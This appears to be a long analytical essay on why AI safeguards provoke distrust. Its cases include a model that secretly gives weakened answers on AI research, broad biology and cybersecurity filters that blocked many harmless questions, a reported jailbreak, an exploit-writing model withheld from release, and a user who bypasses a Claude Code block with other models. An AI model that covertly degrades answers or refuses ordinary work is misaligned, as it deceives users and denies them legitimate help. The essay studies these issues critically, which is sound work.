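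With a hidden limit, a person who gets 20 answers isn't told which ones Anthropic has weakened. To find out, they would have to test the advice, which is slow and expensive if it concerns training a large model. Anthropic can therefore make the filter less strict, so that it misses more of the requests it targets but affects fewer innocent people.

A determined rival could still detect the limit by asking Fable 5 questions to which it already knew good answers and looking for a drop in quality. Anthropic also gave rivals a reason to run this test by describing the limit in the system card. The limit would have been harder to detect if Anthropic had not disclosed it, but any later discovery would then have been far more damaging.

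Hiding the limit also affected people it was never aimed at. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic wanted to affect as few users as possible and ended up doing the opposite. Anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could now wonder whether it was sabotage. He compares three rates, of which only the first comes from Anthropic:

| Situation | Share of requests | Out of 1,000,000 |
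|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic secretly weakens the answer | 0.03% | 300 |
| A visible limit, ten times as broad, hands the request to Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Users worry about a hidden limit | 3% | 30,000 |

In this illustration, the hidden limit weakens 300 answers and casts doubt on 30,000. The visible limit interrupts ten times as many requests, but those users know what happened and still get an answer from a good model. Mowshowitz thinks the visible limit is clearly better, and the comparison is persuasive if worry spreads that far. But his 3% is a guess that nobody can check against a survey.

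The worry appears to have spread. Mowshowitz saw many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must be well above 0.03%. According to The Next Web, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently on graphics chips. The limit may well have covered that work, or the model may simply have made mistakes. SemiAnalysis had no notice to show which was true, and Anthropic could not easily prove to an outsider that it had not interfered with a particular answer.

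When it apologized, Anthropic also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Soon afterwards, a reader of Lambert's newsletter reported that Fable 5 had flagged a question about why a niche 2012 paper on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, had inspired so little later work. The reader called the classifier "embarrassingly overeager", but knew which question had triggered it and could ask another model.

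Anthropic could also have waited until it had a classifier that was both visible and precise. After the reversal, Lambert argued for this in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, saying that a company should not release a model if it can't meet its own safety targets. Anthropic had to choose between hidden limits and imprecise ones partly because of when it released the model.

### The visible blocks

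The biology filter was a broad limit that users could see. At launch, Fable 5 handed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including the question about protein. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions included all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

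The 36% figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the tester deliberately included subjects likely to trigger the filter. The test also doesn't prove that the filter was stricter on school biology than on virology, since a gap of four questions out of 15 could be chance. But it shows that the filter treated basic biology as dangerous while allowing questions on unrelated subjects.

The cybersecurity filter could also interrupt ordinary technical work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming and computing tasks. Safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, which Opus 4.8 then finished. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards removed, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

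Anthropic could report the 20.9% because each fallback leaves a record. Outside testers can also count visible fallbacks, although the blocks kept several testers from evaluating the model fully. A hidden limit would have been worse for them because, if Fable 5 had done badly on a test of AI research skills, they could not have told whether the model was weak or Anthropic had weakened it.

People complained loudly about the visible blocks, but mostly about competence and convenience. A researcher who works on language models for genomes commented on Lambert's newsletter that they would not even try Fable 5. Lambert expected many false positives at first and said, "that's life". Once the limit on AI research became visible, he found it easy to test whether the model would work for him. He still thought the restriction was a mistake and wanted Anthropic to exempt academics and non-profit researchers.

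On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers. It did so because of a US government export-control directive, not because of the backlash. The directive barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could comply only by shutting it off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the directive followed work by Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. The government was worried that the safeguards were too weak at the same time as users were complaining that they were too strict.

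The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July with stricter cybersecurity filters. Within days, some users reported that the model had become worse, blocked basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding. Others objected to new usage limits. These July complaints are poor evidence about the original safeguards, because Anthropic had just added new ones and was also changing its prices.

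The biology filter stayed broad until 7 August, when Anthropic released an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had asked internal and outside experts to comment on the new rules. Users could now expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Fable 5 still handed over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than students.

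On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and loosened the cybersecurity filter as well. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. That is a commercial cost rather than a sign of distrust. Fable 5.1 still had limits in both biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's system card.

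### Hidden and visible limits in one product

Fable 5 allows an unusually close comparison, because the same company put hidden and visible limits into the same model on the same day.

| | Frontier AI development, as launched | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| What the user received | A deliberately weaker answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| Notice to the user | None | Every time |
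| Where Anthropic described it | System card | Launch post and system card |
| Reach | About 0.03% of traffic | Part of the fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| Typical complaint | Anthropic is misleading us | The filter is too broad |
| What Anthropic did | Made it visible within two days | Narrowed it in August and September |

The two figures for reach measure different things, but the visible limits almost certainly interrupted many more people. The hidden limit still led to the accusations of sabotage and the quickest retreat. If distrust depended mainly on how often a safeguard gets in the way, the biology filter should have done the most damage to Anthropic's reputation for honesty. This fits the idea that concealment feels like a betrayal, especially since some of the critics were safety researchers who had trusted Anthropic more than its competitors.

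However, the limits differed in more than visibility, so the comparison was not an experiment. Most importantly, the hidden limit also protected Anthropic's business. A filter against rival AI developers may slow down the company's competitors, whereas a filter against biological weapons loses it customers. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, which gave people another reason to look for a commercial motive. So did a heading in the revised system card, where the company calls the original version "our competitive use safeguards".

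The hidden limit also affected a different group, AI researchers, who read system cards and have large audiences online. High-school students who lost their biology tutor for two months were less likely to make the news. Anthropic had faced complaints earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, so some developers were already inclined to suspect it of hiding things.

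A few details help separate these causes. Lambert wrote that he had lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over a restriction on access, and that he had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually. His testimony compares the two directly, but it is one person's judgement of how he would have felt. Anthropic later made the limit visible but kept the restriction and its commercial benefit. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore his trust, while Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly settled.

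The distillation filter protects Anthropic's business by making Claude harder to copy, but it was visible from the start and seems to have caused much less anger than the hidden limit. This suggests that a commercial motive alone was not enough to cause the uproar. The comparison is imperfect because few ordinary customers try to distil a model, so few had reason to feel targeted.

OpenAI had no obvious competitive reason to route distressed ChatGPT users to a reasoning model, though it may have wanted to reduce its legal risk. Users still complained of secrecy, which suggests that a safeguard people can't easily see can cause suspicion even when it doesn't hinder a competitor. But these users had also lost a model they were fond of, and many would have been angry however clearly OpenAI had labelled the switch.

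Hidden limits don't always cause an outcry. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company trains its models to hold back on topics such as sex and violence, often in ways that users can't see. People generally tolerate this, perhaps because they don't notice it, accept its purpose, or see a difference between a model that was always reserved and one that its maker secretly weakens when a particular customer asks for help.

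## Models withheld as too dangerous

The strictest safeguard is to withhold a model from the public. OpenAI did this with its best language model in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies warned that people could misuse their models, and sceptics treated the warnings as advertisements.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and said it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model, its training data or its training code.

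OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it was worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. The phrase "too dangerous" appeared in a *Wired* headline but not in OpenAI's post. An essay on Zeus News quotes the headline as an example of the press coverage.

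Academics who work on language technology reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it back except to attract media attention. The AI researcher Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies, as The Next Web reported. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" and told The Verge (2019) that secrecy by rich laboratories put academics at a big disadvantage.

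These complaints are in tension, because academics lose little by being denied a model that is nothing special. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI explained the decision more simply in VentureBeat, saying the company was not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm.

In May, OpenAI switched to a staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals so that it could look for misuse after each one. It shared the biggest versions early with selected research groups. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training.

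| Month in 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | Share of full size |
|---|---:|---:|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported research from Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

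When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. One partner had demonstrated that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but this was not a case of actual misuse.

For most of the year the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of misuse doesn't prove that the caution was pointless. But readers found the August version's texts nearly as credible as the full model's, scoring them 6.72 out of 10 against 6.91. If the August version caused no visible trouble, the full one was unlikely to cause much. OpenAI's worries were probably exaggerated for a model of that quality, although the company had expressed them more tentatively than the headlines suggested.

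### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws before models with similar skills became common. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

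Anthropic claimed a leap in the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and to write exploits, which use those weaknesses to make a program do something its owner never authorised. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

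Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic could point to specific damage that its model might do. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting it. In a test on known weaknesses in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

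However, outsiders could not examine most of the evidence. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but 99% were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Anthropic had not yet reported how many were confirmed. It concluded that the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt".

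Within days of the warning, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury secretary called bank executives to an emergency meeting about the model, according to Mashable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life by turning off a security feature, that openly available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He still thought the demonstration proved that society needed better regulation and technical defences.

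Simon Willison, who later criticised the hidden limit in Fable 5, supported Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. The Decoder quotes him as saying that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be warranted.

### What outside tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

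Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. This supports Marcus's point that the tests were easier than real life, although the model's success against weakly defended networks is worrying in itself because there are many of them.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they relied on results for an early version of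 Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received.

Epoch AI was less sure about Anthropic's claim that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

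In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

Marcus was therefore partly right about finding flaws, but wrong if he meant that the model was only slightly better at exploits than earlier ones. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'" and thought that wide access would force companies to fix vulnerabilities much faster. AISI's tests are the most independent evidence here, because much of the rest comes from Anthropic or from partners it had given credits.

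### The warning as an advertisement

In June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with new filters, Marcus repeated the charge that such warnings are advertisements. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described a routine of "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, had since moved to Anthropic.

A warning about a model also advertises its power. In April, people who had never heard of exploits learned that Anthropic had a model that could write them. The company published the model's mathematics and science scores at the same time.

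Outsiders mostly couldn't check the warning on 7 April, but they could check more of it later. Engineers could inspect the OpenBSD flaw once there was a fix, AISI tested the model, and partners such as curl's maintainers reported unflattering results. With GPT-2, other groups could build their own version. But the company still decides who gets access, so the public can't assume that somebody will always check.

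Anthropic plausibly gained from withholding the model. DeepLearning.AI's article argues that a company whose model is ahead of its competitors has little to lose by creating a buzz before it starts selling. Marcus says Anthropic's valuation leapt after the announcement. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. But Anthropic also gave up about two months of sales to the public. The $100 million in credits it gave partners cost it less than that, because the figure uses Anthropic's own prices, and partners who got used to the model would have to pay for it later.

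Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the warning is false. A locksmith who discovers that a popular lock opens with a hairpin will sell more of his own locks by telling people, but his warning is still true. A sceptic could use the same argument against any profitable warning, so it can't be used to distinguish true warnings from false ones.

The argument is right that a warning is weak evidence on its own, since a company with a mediocre model would also benefit from the publicity. Someone who had only Anthropic's word in April could reasonably reserve judgement, but by June the better question was whether AISI and Epoch AI had made mistakes.

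The release of Fable 5 doesn't prove that the April warning was insincere either. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to make models of this class widely available once it had developed safeguards. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the company now had more confidence in those safeguards. The upcoming stock market listing may also have influenced the release date.

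### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have also accused Anthropic of using warnings of danger to shape the law. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Under the proposal, the government could also block training or releases.

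David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. He said that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of complying, especially with a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A hypothetical $5 million audit, for example, would cost 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

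VandeHei and Allen answer, as safety advocates have long argued, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. That is a reason to regulate some small models, but it doesn't show that the cost would be reasonable. A law that covered only the most capable models would avoid most of Sacks's objection, but it could still protect Anthropic from a start-up that wanted to build a rival to Claude.

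*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks had already told the companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he said he preferred to rely on product liability. Anthropic has slowed down a little. Amodei wrote in November that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Such delays are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because the company gives something up even if Congress does nothing.

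Some people who want stricter regulation share the suspicion. The political scientist Dave Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier* that Amodei was right about the dangers of a commercial race, but that his company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale, and that outside monitors would achieve little without serious government penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

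Karpf and Noah were responding to events in September, before Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block models, which would partly meet Karpf's demand for enforcement. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledged that people accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

The charge of regulatory capture can be true even if the danger is real, because a company may describe a hazard accurately and still recommend the remedy that suits it best. Evidence that Mythos Preview writes good exploits therefore does not refute Sacks. That would take an analysis of who would pay for the rules and who would benefit.

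### A danger that officials confirmed

In December 2026, governments told the public about an AI discovery before the companies described it. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately described "a significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive networks to move to newer standards faster.

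The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms but said there was no immediate threat and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

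On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, had consulted officials about what to disclose, and would not publish their methods. They also moved up their own deadline for adopting the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

This is much stronger support than Anthropic's word alone. Whitehouse had no product to sell, and the companies are competitors. But his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he didn't tell journalists whether British experts had reproduced it. His confirmation also gives little indication of how serious the weaknesses are. The companies still had an interest in how people took the news, since they argued in their statement against slowing legitimate research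 on cryptography.

The confirmation did not calm people. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a "messy and confusing" disclosure in which the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation. Some people feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Officials had urged haste while denying an immediate threat, much as the texts about phone masts recommended extra precautions after calling the existing limits adequate.

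Bitcoin also relies on cryptography that the discoveries might affect. Its price rose about 3% around the time of the joint statement but had fallen back by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The Rupture Brief accepted that the flaws were real but objected that knowledge of them was becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

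Outside confirmation may therefore have moved the argument from whether the danger exists to how bad it is and who should know about it. That would be some progress, but a few days of news coverage can't show whether anyone who doubted Anthropic in April changed their mind. The finding also differed from the one in April, and this time governments spoke first.

### After a warning that seemed exaggerated

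People who remember a warning as a false alarm have a reason to doubt the next one. An example with invented figures shows how much the doubt can matter. If 20% of new models are seriously dangerous, and companies warn about 90% of those and 10% of harmless models, a model with a warning has a 69% chance of being dangerous. Someone who concludes from GPT-2 that companies warn about half of all harmless models should put the chance at 31%.

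If an outside tester then confirms the danger, and such testers are right about 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, the trusting person's estimate rises from 69% to 95% and the sceptic's from 31% to 80%. Confirmation raises the estimate most among people who have stopped believing the company, provided they believe the tester.

Critics of Mythos Preview compared Anthropic's decision to withhold it with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019. Marcus treated GPT-2 as an earlier example of the same showmanship, and DeepLearning.AI's article said that Anthropic's approach came "right out of OpenAI’s early playbook". OpenAI's caution thus damaged Anthropic's credibility seven years later, partly because some of the same people worked at both companies. But these are the opinions of a few commentators, and they don't show how much GPT-2 affected the wider public, most of whom had probably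 never heard of it.

GPT-2 was also a poor reason to dismiss Mythos Preview. OpenAI had feared that people would misuse convincing text, while Anthropic could show working exploits and flaws that engineers went on to fix. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, said in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent for future projects.

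People may even attribute to a company warnings it never gave. A reader who commented on Marcus's April post remembered a 2024 rumour that OpenAI's o1 model was too dangerous to release, and called this a common trick for grabbing headlines. Marcus's readers were also told that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release, but the system card quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Trent, 2026) used drier wording, saying that a "large increase in capabilities" had led the company not to make the model generally available.

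## Safeguards taken for political bias, surveillance or outside control

People who dismiss a warning about a dangerous model usually think the company is exaggerating. Other critics say the safeguard itself does harm, by promoting the company's politics, spying on its customers or letting the company keep control of something it has sold. Google, Apple and Anthropic have each faced one of these accusations, and each accusation was partly true.

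### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. Within three weeks, the feature had caused outrage by producing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refusing to draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google paused the feature on 22 February and apologised the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

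Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failings of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. It also wanted pictures to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range would be wrong. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

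Raghavan didn't describe the tuning in technical detail, but an invented rule shows how the false pictures could arise. Suppose the software adds "of various ethnicities" to every request for a picture of people that doesn't specify an ethnicity. This works well for "a person walking a dog", but the software also adds the words to "a German soldier in 1943", and the picture comes out false. To avoid this, the developer has to teach the system to recognise historical settings, and has to think of testing them before launch.

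The refusals were ordinary false positives, but they looked political because of whom they affected. If a chatbot draws a Black family and declines to draw a white one, users will suspect that somebody intended the difference. But excessive caution could produce the same pattern by accident, for instance if a model that had learned to avoid racist pictures treated the word "white" as a warning sign.

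Critics were right that Gemini's pictures were false and that Google had built a judgement about representation into the product. Someone who typed "Viking" could not see that judgement being applied. There is much less support for the claim that Google wanted to erase white people from history. Raghavan's denial proves little, but a company with that aim would have had little reason to want pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. Still, if Gemini did refuse white subjects more often than others, that was unfair to users whatever Google intended. Anyone could have tested for this by sending pairs of requests that differed only in the ethnicity they named.

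### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, 17 months after the pause, President Trump signed an executive order about the AI that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) doesn't name Google, but it describes a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. It also cites "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. Fox Business had linked that complaint to Gemini too, so both examples may be about the same product.

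Google said it had overlooked the exceptions, while the order implies that the developer knowingly valued diversity over accuracy. The pictures would look the same in both cases, but Google's internal instructions and test results might show whether the error was intentional.

The order tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first requires models to be truthful and historically accurate. The second bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Companies may meet the second by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The order therefore treats political bias partly as a problem of concealment. A developer could apparently keep a rule about showing a range of people if users could easily find it, but the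 accuracy principle would still rule out the historically inaccurate Vikings.

The order's best-known example also falls partly outside its scope, because Gemini's pictures came from Imagen 2, an image generator, and the two principles apply to language models. Under the order, later guidance is to cover how agencies should decide about other kinds of AI.

Some people will distrust a model because it complies with the order. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of the ideology it is meant to keep out. A user who thinks these words describe real problems could see a compliant model as politically biased in the opposite direction. Google can't tune a model to satisfy both that user and the people who were angry about the Vikings, but it could show both what it chose.

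### Whether filters discredit AI safety

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think that conspicuous content filters harm their cause. They argue that when a company blocks swear words or famous faces and calls it safety, users see censorship or an attempt to avoid lawsuits. Those users would then think of the filter when they hear "AI safety" used about much greater dangers, and stop listening. People who already believe that technology companies favour the political left may be especially quick to dismiss the warnings.

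Supporters of this argument want companies to admit when a filter exists for legal reasons, and to use different words for preventing offence and preventing catastrophe. They also suggest leaving unwanted material out of the training data where possible, because users find this less oppressive than refused requests.

Critics reply that researchers who study catastrophic risks were at odds with those who study present harms, such as discrimination, long before these filters existed, so a few blocked pictures make little difference. They add that filters stop real abuse, such as tricking a chatbot into threatening people. Complaints come from the left as well as the right, with people on the left objecting when filters block sex education or gay and lesbian topics.

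Neither side has good evidence about the wider public. The case for reputational damage rests largely on social media posts found by searching for phrases such as "AI safety", which can't show how common the view is. Dean Ball also had no survey data when he made a similar argument about Claude Fable 5's hidden limit.

The advice to keep safeguards out of users' sight looks risky after Gemini, because Google's adjustment for diversity was hidden and users were furious when they saw what it did. The advice to admit legal motives seems sounder, because a company that states its own interest leaves people less to uncover. Researchers could test this by changing one sentence in a refusal so that it states the legal motive.

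### Apple's plan to scan photos

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos that iPhones upload to iCloud, its online storage service, for child sexual abuse material. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) points out that Apple presented this plan on the same web page as two other child safety measures, which affected different products and people. This probably made the plan harder for users to understand.

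*Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) and the blog Educated Guesswork describe most of the process:

1. Apple starts with a database of hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from known abuse images. It puts a scrambled copy on each iPhone, so the owner can't read the codes.
2. Software called NeuralHash picks out the main features of each photo, calculates a hash from them and compares it with the database.
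3. The phone uploads the photo to iCloud with an encrypted "safety voucher". Apple can't read any vouchers until the account has more than a set number of matches.
4. Apple then compares reduced versions of the matching photos with the database again, using a second kind of hash, and an employee looks at those that still match.

Apple planned to report confirmed abuse images to the authorities, according to Cult of Mac.

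Apple claimed that the chance of a false positive was one in a trillion, mainly because of the threshold in step 3. Some invented figures show why a threshold is effective. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches the database by accident, and someone has 10,000 photos. The chance of at least one accidental match is about 1 in 100, but the chance of at least five is about 1 in 1.2 trillion. This assumes that the accidental matches are independent. Someone could break that assumption by sending a victim harmless pictures altered to match, and Apple added the second hash to catch these.

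The main objection, which a low error rate did not answer, was that the system would look for whatever was in the database. A repressive government could order Apple to add pictures of a banned flag or a protest, and NeuralHash would find those just as accurately. Owners couldn't check for this because they couldn't read the codes on their phones. Apple said it would refuse such demands, but someone who trusted Apple completely could still object, because others might force it to comply.

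Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 (IAPP, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*, 2023). It gave its fullest explanation the following August, after the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, told the company it would campaign on the issue. In a letter replying to the group, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that Apple could not carry out the plan "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users" (Apple, 2023, quoted in TidBITS, 2023). He also warned that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", according to AppleInsider.

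The reasons Apple gave in its letter were largely the objections critics had raised in 2021. One commentator in *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* wondered why Apple had ever decided to ship the system. Another, Nick Heer, noticed that Apple was now warning that the scanner could be repurposed for wider surveillance, which it had earlier said it would refuse to do. The worry about what the system made possible was justified, at least by Apple's own later judgement. But nothing suggests that Apple secretly wanted to spy on its customers, and the system never ran, so no government had a chance to misuse it.

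The withdrawal also had a downside for abused children. The Heat Initiative's website describes a man who photographed and filmed his abuse of his partner's daughter. Children like this girl had the most to gain from the scanner, but the complaints Apple heard came from customers, not from them. Sarah Gardner, who leads the Heat Initiative, praised the original plan and asked Apple why it had backed down.

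### Reports to the police and identity checks

Chatbot companies can examine far more than Apple proposed to, because they store conversations on their own servers, where software can look for new threats as well as copies of known images. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its systems passed conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat of serious violence to the police. Users who had confided in ChatGPT learned that another person might read what they wrote. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

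Six months later, critics faulted OpenAI for reporting too little. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the company confirmed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous year but had not told the police. It said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation.

Both complaints can be reasonable, because a company that lowers its threshold for reporting users will report more dangerous people and many more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, the company reports 200 people, including 10 of the 50. Under a looser rule, it reports 20,000 people, including 30 of the 50. The looser rule gives the police 20 more attackers and 19,780 more innocent people, some of whom were writing crime novels or venting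 about a boss. A user may fear a wrongful report, while a parent may fear a missed one. More accurate reviewers could reduce both errors, whereas moving the threshold alone reduces one and increases the other.

Identity checks have drawn a related complaint. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he works on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. To get an exemption, he would have had to wait several business days, give up any special limits on how long Anthropic keeps his data, and send in an identity card or passport. He instead fixed the flaw with openly available models, including the Chinese model GLM 5.3.

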